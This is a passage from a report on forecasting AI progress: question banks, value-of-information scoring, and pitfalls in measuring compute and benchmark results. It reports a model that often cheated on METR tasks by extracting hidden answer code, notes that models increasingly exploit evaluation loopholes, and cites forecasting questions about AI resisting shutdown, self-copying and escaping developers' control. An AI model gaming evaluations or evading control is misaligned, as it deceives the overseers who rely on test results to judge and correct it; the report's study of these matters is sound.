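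Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. There are also prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster spent 90. Despite these incentives, the number of experts completing the survey dropped by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by a further 4% in the third. If people keep leaving, FRI will find it harder to tell whether changes in the expert forecasts come from experts changing their minds or from different people answering.

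Each survey, or wave, has five or six forecasting questions, usually on one theme. The first three waves covered AI progress in general, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. Later waves have covered AI research, geopolitics, the economy, and robotics. FRI sorts the questions into five categories: inputs such as investment and electricity, capabilities, adoption, impacts (which include accidents and job losses), and broad scenarios for the future. It repeats some questions each year and asks others only once, which leaves room for questions about new benchmarks and policy debates.

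The answers take three forms. For an event, panelists give a probability, which FRI scores with the Brier score. For some quantities, they give a single estimate, and FRI squares the error. For most other quantities, they give three figures: one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. If x is the figure for probability q and y is the outcome, the score for that figure is:

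- q(y − x) if the outcome is at or above the figure
- (1 − q)(x − y) if the outcome is below it

Lower scores are better, and the rule rewards a narrow range only when the outcome is close to it. Suppose a panelist forecasts the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 and answers 9%, 18% and 28%, the median answers of LEAP's experts. If the true share is 22%, the three scores are 3.25, 2 and 1.5, or 6.75 in total. A more confident panelist who answered 16%, 18% and 20% would score 5. But if the true share were 40%, the first panelist would score 27.75 and the more confident one 32.

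Questions of this type are useful for testing AI tools because the outcome isn't just Yes or No. If two tools both correctly predicted that data centres would grow, the one with the better estimate of how much would still score higher.

FRI resolves questions from published data or commissioned research where it can. If no data exist by the deadline, it will ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true value. It also plans to try scoring some forecasts against other panelists' forecasts. FRI dropped a question about the use of AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. It also corrected its account of a scenario question after critics pointed out that the panelists had been predicting one another's votes.

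Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of these rationales, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Experts averaged 92 words per explanation. People and language models judge the rationales for the prizes, using criteria that FRI keeps secret so that panelists can't tailor their writing to them. FRI uses the rationales to work out why panelists disagree, and has also turned them into new questions. In the first wave, panelists described AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. FRI listed the common answers in the second wave and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would still consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030.

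The experts' rationales might eventually be as useful as their forecasts for testing AI tools, because testers could compare reasons as well as probabilities, but FRI is still exploring how to publish rationales without compromising privacy.

LEAP improves on an earlier FRI tournament in ways that also help testers compare its panelists with AI tools. Panelists have to answer all or nearly all of the questions, forecast each one once, and work alone instead of in teams. This gives a tester human forecasts on the same questions from about the same date, but small differences in date can matter. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, one question was about the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a new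 and much higher result on 8 May. Only panelists who answered in the last three days could have known that result, so a tester would need each person's submission date to make a fair comparison with a tool.

The deadlines vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, whose questions covered a coding benchmark in 2026 and 2030, the capacity of very large data centres in 2026, 2027 and 2030, and the share of inexperienced people among new hires at large technology companies in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The eighth wave had a question on whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It also repeated a question from the first wave on how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Forecasting Research Institute used the answers of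 the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times to measure how opinions had changed in nine months, although nobody can score either set of answers for 14 years.

### Current questions on Metaculus and RAND's site

In June 2026, Metaculus displayed a list of 24 questions about AI. It hosts many more than these, but the list gives some idea of what a visitor would find. Sorted by subject, they come out as follows:

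- Five are about chips. All of these concern either Chinese-made chips or smuggling into China, and none is about the size of training runs.
- Six are about capabilities, including benchmark scores and the arrival of general AI.
- Two are about company conduct: whether AI labs will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines, and whether they will help users recognise AI-generated content.
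- Three are about governments. Only one of these concerns a law, which would require cybersecurity around AI models. The others are about nationalising AI companies and a declaration by a US president.
- Three are about AI causing harm.
- Five are about something else, such as revenue, employment or whether an AI-written song will reach the Billboard Hot 100.

This sorting involves some judgement, but moving one or two questions wouldn't change the pattern. The governance questions also have deadlines that make them poorly suited to testing. Of the two on company conduct, one had a deadline of July 2024 and the other runs until the end of 2034. The earliest deadline given for any of the three on governments is the end of 2029. A tester who wanted results by the end of 2026 could use only four questions from the whole list: two on benchmarks, one on a Chinese chip order and the one about the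 song.

The five questions on companies and governments also attracted few forecasters. None had more than 59, and the one on nationalisation had three. By comparison, about 1,700 people had forecast when "weakly general" AI would arrive, and 1,900 had done so for a more demanding version. With so few forecasters, the tester may lack a good human score to compare with the tool's, even when the governance questions resolve.

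Metaculus also has a collection of questions about jobs, the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode with Metaculus' chief executive (Frazier and Turan, 2026), discusses the hub's forecasts, which include a possible fall in overall employment by 2035. These forecasts matter to anyone planning for AI's economic effects but are of little help in predicting how companies or regulators will behave.

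The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks questions about AI, on topics such as training runs of 10^27 FLOP and governments declaring that they have AGI. It also asks about many other subjects, so a tester would have to pick out the AI questions.

### Where coverage is thin

In the table, a tick means the collection has at least one known question on the subject, and a number shows how many. A blank cell means no such question was found, though one may exist. "Regulation" includes other government action.

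| Collection | Compute | Capabilities | Company conduct | Regulation | Incidents | Typical time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of 76 questions (about 2019) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | One to five years |
| Forecasting AI Progress (2020) | | ✓ | | | | Within the tournament, or over two years |
| Steinhardt's group (2021) | 2 | 4 | | | | One to four years |
| Arb's long list and the Metaculus series (2023) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | One year to several decades |
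| AI Digest surveys (2025 and 2026) | | ✓ | | | | Up to a year |
| LEAP (2025 onwards) | ✓ | ✓ | Hiring only | | ✓ | Months to decades |
| Metaculus list (June 2026) | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Often 2030, or no fixed date |
| RAND (2025 onwards) | ✓ | | | ✓ | | Up to about 20 months |

Capabilities are by far the best-covered subject, partly because capability questions are the easiest to write. A benchmark already has a score, a public leaderboard and someone who updates it. A question about whether a company will keep a safety promise is harder to write because the writer has to decide what counts as the promise, what counts as breaking it and how outsiders would find out.

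Compute questions are also fairly common, but they cover different things. Steinhardt's group and RAND asked about training runs, LEAP's questions are about electricity and data-centre capacity, and the recent Metaculus questions are about the chip trade. A tool could be good at forecasting how many data centres companies will build but unable to predict how they will divide the computing power between training and serving customers.

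Questions about incidents have become more common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was devoted to harms. FRI asked for many of the forecasts under specific scenarios for AI progress, to estimate roughly how much danger rapid progress would add. The answers help people decide how worried to be, but some of the questions are hard to use for testing forecasting tools. One headline question is about a major harmful event by 2050 and may not resolve until then, and a forecast that assumes rapid progress can't be scored if progress is slow.

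The largest gap in coverage is company conduct and regulation. Neither is among LEAP's five categories, although a few such questions might fit under inputs or impacts, and no question in LEAP's first wave was about a law or a company's safety practices. Arb's list has a section on both subjects, but most of its ideas still need resolution criteria and a deadline. The collections also barely cover governments outside the United States and Europe. The June 2026 Metaculus list mentions China only as a maker, buyer or smuggling destination of chips, so it doesn't test what a tool knows about Chinese AI regulation.

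The gap matters because a ministry is likely to want advice on the missing subjects, such as whether companies will follow a voluntary code or how soon a rival government will pass a law. If it tested tools on the existing collections, it would mostly learn which ones are good at predicting benchmark results.

### Collections built to test AI tools

The collections in the table were all built to learn about AI's future or about human forecasters. There seems to be no public question bank built specifically to test AI tools on questions about AI.

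The question banks built for testing AI tools cover world events in general. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one, Autocast, which contains thousands of forecasting questions and a collection of news articles for models to draw on. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so within about a year his group had put six AI questions to people and thousands of general questions to models. More recent banks, including ForecastBench, Metaculus' FutureEval and Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 machine-written questions, contain some AI questions, but their makers didn't choose them to represent the subject. FRI runs both ForecastBench and LEAP, but a copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki presents them as separate projects.

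The obvious next step would be to give each LEAP survey to a set of AI tools on the day it opens, with the same background data that the panelists receive, and later compare the tools' scores with the panel's. An organisation doing this would have to collect the tools' answers before FRI publishes the panel's forecasts. It might also want to exclude tools from questions about their own developers. LEAP's panelists can decline to answer when they have inside information.

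Such a test would build up slowly, because LEAP asks five or six questions a month and would take 15 to 18 months to reach 90. Many of those questions would resolve in 2030 or later. Asking about the same quantity at several deadlines adds only limited evidence, because a tool whose forecast for data centres is too optimistic for 2027 will probably be too optimistic for 2030 as well. LEAP also has few questions on company conduct and regulation, so the tester would have to write those.

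## How are the most informative questions chosen?

A tester who finds too few questions about company conduct and regulation in the existing collections will have to write new ones, and some will be much more informative than others. People who forecast AI's future can measure this with value of information, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to improve beliefs or decisions about a larger question.

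### Value of information

The larger question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, usually can't be settled soon. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She then considers a nearer question, whether an outside tester will report by 2028 that a released AI model can resist being shut down, and gives a Yes a 30% chance. A Yes would raise her probability of catastrophe to 24%, and a No would lower it to 4%. Her current probability must equal the average of these two, weighted by the chance of each answer, and 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% is 10%.

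The simplest measure is the expected size of the shift. She has a 30% chance of moving up by 14 points and a 70% chance of moving down by 6, so she expects to move by 8.4 points on average, in either direction.

Researchers more often measure how much uncertainty the answer would remove. They use entropy, which is one bit for a probability of 50% and zero for a certainty:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

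The value of information is then the entropy now minus the expected entropy after the answer:

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current belief about the distant outcome, q is the chance that the near question resolves Yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the beliefs after a Yes and a No. For the analyst, the formula gives 0.469 − 0.3 × 0.795 − 0.7 × 0.242, or about 0.061 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the near question provides about 13% of the maximum.

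A question can be valuable even if one answer is almost certain. Suppose an analyst gives a 2% chance that developers will lose control of an AI system for more than a month by 2030. A Yes would raise her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 80%, and a No would lower it to 8.6%. This question is expected to provide 0.041 bits of information about catastrophe, compared with 0.007 bits for a question with even odds that would move her to 13% or 7%. Ranking the questions by expected change in probability would reverse their order, because the change is slightly smaller for the first question (2.8 points) than for the second (3 points). Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CruxBench* that such measures are not interchangeable.

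### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find better questions about AI risk, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers work with FRI, and Open Philanthropy funded them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. They found the experts through Open Philanthropy and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. The study defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

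Each interviewee began by estimating the probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best event and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then repeated the exercise for a later date, usually 2050, and often again for 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and has a probability of extinction at the end of each branch. Whoever supplied one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

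FRI's question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events, so the writers sometimes loosened a threshold to make a Yes more likely.

Eight superforecasters gave snap forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The researchers used the results to choose most of the questions for a longer survey, and later added two more. In the end, the superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and 10 existing ones that the researchers had chosen mainly for their popularity on Metaculus and Manifold.

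For each question in the longer survey, the superforecasters were supposed to spend about 20 minutes estimating the chance of a Yes and the chance of extinction given a Yes. The researchers could then use these estimates and the person's overall probability of extinction to calculate the chance of extinction given a No. People often gave inconsistent numbers at first. For example, if someone gives an event a 10% chance and extinction a 20% chance if it happens, their overall probability of extinction must be at least 2%, so it can't be 1%. Eleven experts completed a shorter version with three or six questions each.

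The researchers reported value of information as a percentage of each person's maximum. Without this adjustment, someone who started at 0.1% would give every question a tiny score.

### Which questions ranked highest

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant. These are the average scores for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum:

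| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
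| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on compute is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harm most informative, while experts gave more weight to questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The absence of a capable, aligned system by 2070 would worry the experts but slightly reassure the superforecasters, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built AI that capable.

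These rankings are weak evidence. Only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between individual questions within a group was significant. One superforecaster also strongly affected the results. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI would stop many people from using their money or voting, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of the extinction risk this person saw came from that scenario, so the question provided 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction. Leaving it out would reduce the average for the new 2030 questions by about a third, but they would still be well ahead.

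The comparison with platform questions was also biased towards the new questions, because most of the new ones had already passed a filter based partly on ratings from the same eight superforecasters. The researchers included two questions picked at random from those rated poorly at the filtering stage. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. Writing many candidate questions and discarding most of them may therefore matter as much as interviewing experts.

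People's stated beliefs can change quickly too. When seven of the superforecasters later rated combinations of four top questions, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, mostly because two of them had raised their estimates substantially. They thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Asking about combinations is useful because related questions overlap in the information they provide, so a tester can't add up the scores of individual questions.

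### Questions that would settle disagreements

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also looked for questions whose answers would bring two groups closer to agreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. FRI used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

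One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides (1.2 of 22.7 points). Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are common subjects on forecasting sites, seemed to matter little to either side. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to explore such disagreements: putting one's own probabilities into someone else's tree.

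### Letting AI systems choose

This takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the models had to propose another that would resolve sooner, within a given 30-day window. The researchers then compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the proposed question resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after.

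The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, and picking the moment with the largest price movement, which is only possible in hindsight, would have scored 0.129. Only three models were significantly better than random. Because the researchers used past markets, they had to leave out newer models whose training data might include the outcomes. Current systems may therefore do better. Unrelated news may also have caused some of the price movements.

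The wording of a question had a large effect on how informative it was. For a market on whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders already knew most of what mattered.

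### Importance ratings and decisions

A much quicker method is to have someone rate each question's importance, as Arb did in *AI safety forecasting questions*, using one to three stars. A possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan gets two stars because Taiwan makes almost all the chips used in the largest training runs. But a star rating combines two judgements, since a question can get few stars either because the event is unlikely or because it would change little if it happened. Calculating value of information requires the rater to state both judgements.

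Importance ratings also don't measure whether anyone can answer the question. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) reports a survey in which experts rated research topics for importance and feasibility. The effectiveness of long-term forecasting scored 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any topic.

Value of information, as McCaslin and colleagues measured it, reflects how much an answer would change beliefs, not whether it would change a decision. Suppose a ministry will require licences for large training runs if it puts the risk of a serious accident above 10%, and its current estimate is 12%. The answer to one question would move that estimate to either 30% or 11%, and the answer to another would move it to either 14% or 8%. The first question removes more uncertainty on average (0.009 bits against 0.006), but only the second could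 change the ministry's decision, because 8% is below the threshold.

This way of thinking favours governance questions. People who want a law requiring independent tests of AI models need to know how likely legislators are to pass one. Writing down a probability makes them think carefully about the politics, and a bad forecast may show them what they had overlooked. The extinction ratings give this argument little support, because the superforecasters gave a popular question about restricting compute only 0.13% of the maximum. But a question that doesn't change someone's view of extinction can still help a ministry decide which law to draft.

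### Why informative questions can be poor tests

A good question for testing tools is one on which better and worse tools are likely to give very different forecasts, because a forecast that differs from the true probability by d worsens a tool's Brier score by d² on average. Bosse and colleagues told the AI agent that reviewed their questions to check that more research should lead to a different forecast and that the question had "high entropy", meaning that its answer is hard to predict. A coin toss has high entropy, but more research would not change the forecast.

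In principle, questions with uncertain answers are good for both purposes. A near-term question can't provide more information about a distant one than the entropy of its own answer, so a question with a 2% chance of Yes can provide at most 0.14 bits, while one with a 50% chance can provide up to one bit.

The uncertain, near-term questions written so far don't change beliefs about extinction very much. The superforecasters gave a 43% chance that an AI would pass a particular Turing test by 2030, but that question provided only 0.27% of the maximum information. They gave their two most informative questions average probabilities of 6% and 16%. For the experts, the main problem is that the informative questions take too long to resolve. Questions with later deadlines provided 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. All 13 new questions have deadlines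 in 2030 or later, which is too late for a ministry choosing a tool now.

Waiting until 2030 might not settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove accurate.

The best test questions also depend on which tools are being compared. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes choosing cognitive tests by how much they reveal per minute, and notes that the most informative tests for average forecasters may differ from those for the top 10%. The same probably applies to forecasting questions. A tester comparing two strong tools should first try questions on other strong tools and keep the ones on which those tools disagree.

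### A portfolio for both purposes

A ministry could divide 100 questions into three parts. This table uses invented figures for a typical question in each part and an analyst who starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe. The last column assumes that the better tool is right and the weaker one is off by 15 percentage points in the first part, 10 in the second and 1 in the third.

| Part | Example | Chance of Yes | Belief after Yes / No | Value of information | Better tool's expected Brier advantage |
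|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ranking questions | Will a named company publish a safety report within 30 days of its next model release? | 50% | 9.5% / 10.5% | 0.0002 bits | 0.0225 |
| 30 bridging questions | Will a government laboratory report within 18 months that a released model can copy itself to other computers unaided? | 40% | 13% / 8% | 0.005 bits | 0.0100 |
| 10 warning questions | Will developers lose control of an AI system for more than a month by 2030? | 2% | 80% / 8.6% | 0.041 bits | 0.0001 |

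The ranking questions are for choosing a tool. They should resolve within a few months and cover all five subjects, so that benchmark questions don't dominate the result. In this example they account for 1.35 of the better tool's total expected advantage of about 1.65, though the ministry would learn almost nothing about catastrophe from most of them.

Bridging questions provide nearly all the rest of that advantage and can also inform decisions. To find them, the ministry could ask its officials which events in the next 18 months would change their plans, and keep those with a 20% to 80% chance of happening. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, so this part would take 15 to 30 interviews.

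The warning questions contribute only 0.001 to the expected advantage, so the ministry should leave them out of the ranking. They are meant to help the ministry prepare for events that would change its mind. Officials could record each tool's forecast and reasons, and agree in advance what they would do if the answer were Yes. FRI has suggested looking for such "red and green flags", which would greatly change one side's view even if they are very unlikely.

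A ministry that has already chosen a tool could replace most of the ranking questions with bridging ones, keeping enough ranking questions to notice if an update makes the tool worse.

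## What goes wrong with questions about compute and capabilities?

Questions about compute and capabilities seem the easiest to resolve because the answer is a number that somebody else publishes. Developers also release models often enough for a tester to collect many results in a year. A ministry that wanted 60 quick ranking questions would naturally start with these.

The people who measure compute and capabilities keep changing their methods. Between the day a question opens and its deadline, they may correct a formula, replace the tasks, or test the same model in two ways and get very different scores. A tool can then lose points even though it was right about AI progress.

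### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from compute trends but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, with records up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed (the developer keeps the weights private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the weights). Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026.

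The record also depends heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a single mistake in METR's method could affect all 52.

This is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe only the sample Costa chose. Costa picked systems partly because they had the records the original analysis needed, which may have inflated METR's share. METR's 52 results also seem to count 26 models twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon. Counting each model once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%, still a majority. None of Costa's 35 open-weight systems has a horizon, but METR has measured some open models. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

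Costa also compared models' time horizons on two versions of METR's test. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result version 1.1. For the seven models compared, each doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a 16-fold difference between two models' horizons on version 1.0 would be about 28-fold on version 1.1, and a horizon that doubled every six months on version 1.0 would double about every five on version 1.1.

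A question writer therefore can't convert an old threshold by multiplying it by a constant. The exact relationship is uncertain, though, because there are only seven models. Costa estimates that about 31 models would be needed to reliably detect a 10% departure from a simple shift.

### When compute is an estimate

RAND may have to use Epoch AI's estimates to resolve its question about a training run of 10^27 FLOP, because developers don't always disclose how much compute they used.

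An outsider can estimate the compute in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the length of the run, and the fraction of the chips' capacity that the developer used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trained a model for 120 days on 100,000 chips that could each perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. If the company used 35% of the capacity, the total would be 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the answer to RAND's question would be No. At 40%, the total would be 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP and the answer would be Yes. An outsider might well not know which percentage was right, or might revise the estimate after RAND had scored everyone.

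Revisions to old estimates can also invalidate a question. When RAND's question opened, the largest known model had used about half the threshold amount of compute. If Epoch later doubled its estimate for that model, RAND might have to void the question, because a developer would have reached the threshold before the question opened.

A safer question would ask for the central estimate that Epoch displays on a particular date and ignore later changes. The writer also has to decide how to resolve the question if Epoch displays no estimate. Counting a missing estimate as a No would reward tools for predicting secrecy, which is reasonable to forecast but should be a separate question. All 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had compute estimates, so voiding the questions without one would leave mostly questions about open models, and the tester would learn little about how well a tool forecasts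 closed ones.

Outside auditors can help a little. In November, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on non-public information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR's judgment could resolve a question about whether compute was the cause, but not one about how many FLOP Anthropic used. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

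### One model, several time horizons

Suppose a question had opened in early February 2026 on whether METR would report a 50% time horizon above 13 hours by the end of March. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. If the cut was the full 20%, the earlier figure would have been about 15 hours. The question could then have resolved Yes if someone checked the chart in February, but No if they waited until the deadline.

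As METR (2026) explains, it models a system's chance of completing a task as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had included a penalty that kept β too small, so the curves were too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

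Other choices make just as much difference. When METR's analyst replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. More revisions are plausible, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the times for the rest.

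The February question would have been easy to resolve if it had specified the figure for version 1.1 on METR's page at noon UTC on 31 March, including corrections made by then and ignoring later ones. The answer would have been No. Forecasters would still have had to allow for the possibility of a correction, but they would have known that any correction made by the deadline would count.

A harder case came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

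| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a question had asked whether any model would pass 24 hours, the standard method would have given a No and the other two a Yes. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, so a cautious resolver might have refused to use them. The question would have needed to name the standard method. It would also have needed to say whether a figure counts if METR publishes it only in a separate report, because in mid-August the newest entry in the chart's update log was still from 8 May. Such cases may become more common, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes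 in evaluations more often.

METR warns that it may skip releases and that its time-horizon chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks instead of the full suite. The answer to a question about "the highest time horizon METR reports" therefore depends partly on METR's workload and priorities. A question writer could reduce this problem by naming a model that METR has already measured, or by adding a second question about whether METR will measure the next one.

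METR changed its measurements again on 20 November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, so the result depends partly on the researchers' judgement. A question that asked only about "METR's time horizon" at the end of 2026 could now refer to either set of tasks.

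### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each task, passes on the model's actions and controls what the model can remember between actions. The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

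The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness.

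A question asking whether any model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, according to ARC Prize, names the benchmark, threshold, deadline and source, yet both answers are defensible. The writer could have avoided this by specifying the harness ARC Prize was using when the question opened. There was some warning in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the settings' effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels.

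Resolvers who rely on news reports can still resolve questions incorrectly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

The answer to a question can also depend on who runs the test. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which show Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 59.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. But Anthropic's own results put Opus 5.5 ahead, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. A question asking whether Opus 5.5 outscored Astra would therefore resolve No on Artificial Analysis's scores and Yes on Anthropic's.

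### Faulty and saturated benchmarks

Errors in a benchmark can change what a question about its scores means. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate as the rest, and every error made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 58% on the old version. The true limit was probably higher, since not every error changes an answer, but a question about reaching 90% on Tier 4 would still have meant something quite different before and after June.

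The question could have specified that it would allow corrections to existing problems but not new problems. It should also have specified who would report the score. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives Astra's score on the corrected version as 97.6%, while OpenAI gives 98%. A threshold of 98% would have been met only if the score was rounded.

OpenAI, one of the main users of SWE-bench Verified, no longer supports this set of 500 programming problems as a benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of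 the problems in training. A very high score might therefore mean that a model remembered the expected answers.

A question about the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2026 could still be scored if its rules named an independent tracker and specified that criticism of the benchmark would not void the question. This may be good enough for testing a tool, which deserves credit for correctly forecasting the published figure even if that figure is a poor measure of coding. But the question would have lost most of its value to someone trying to learn about AI progress.

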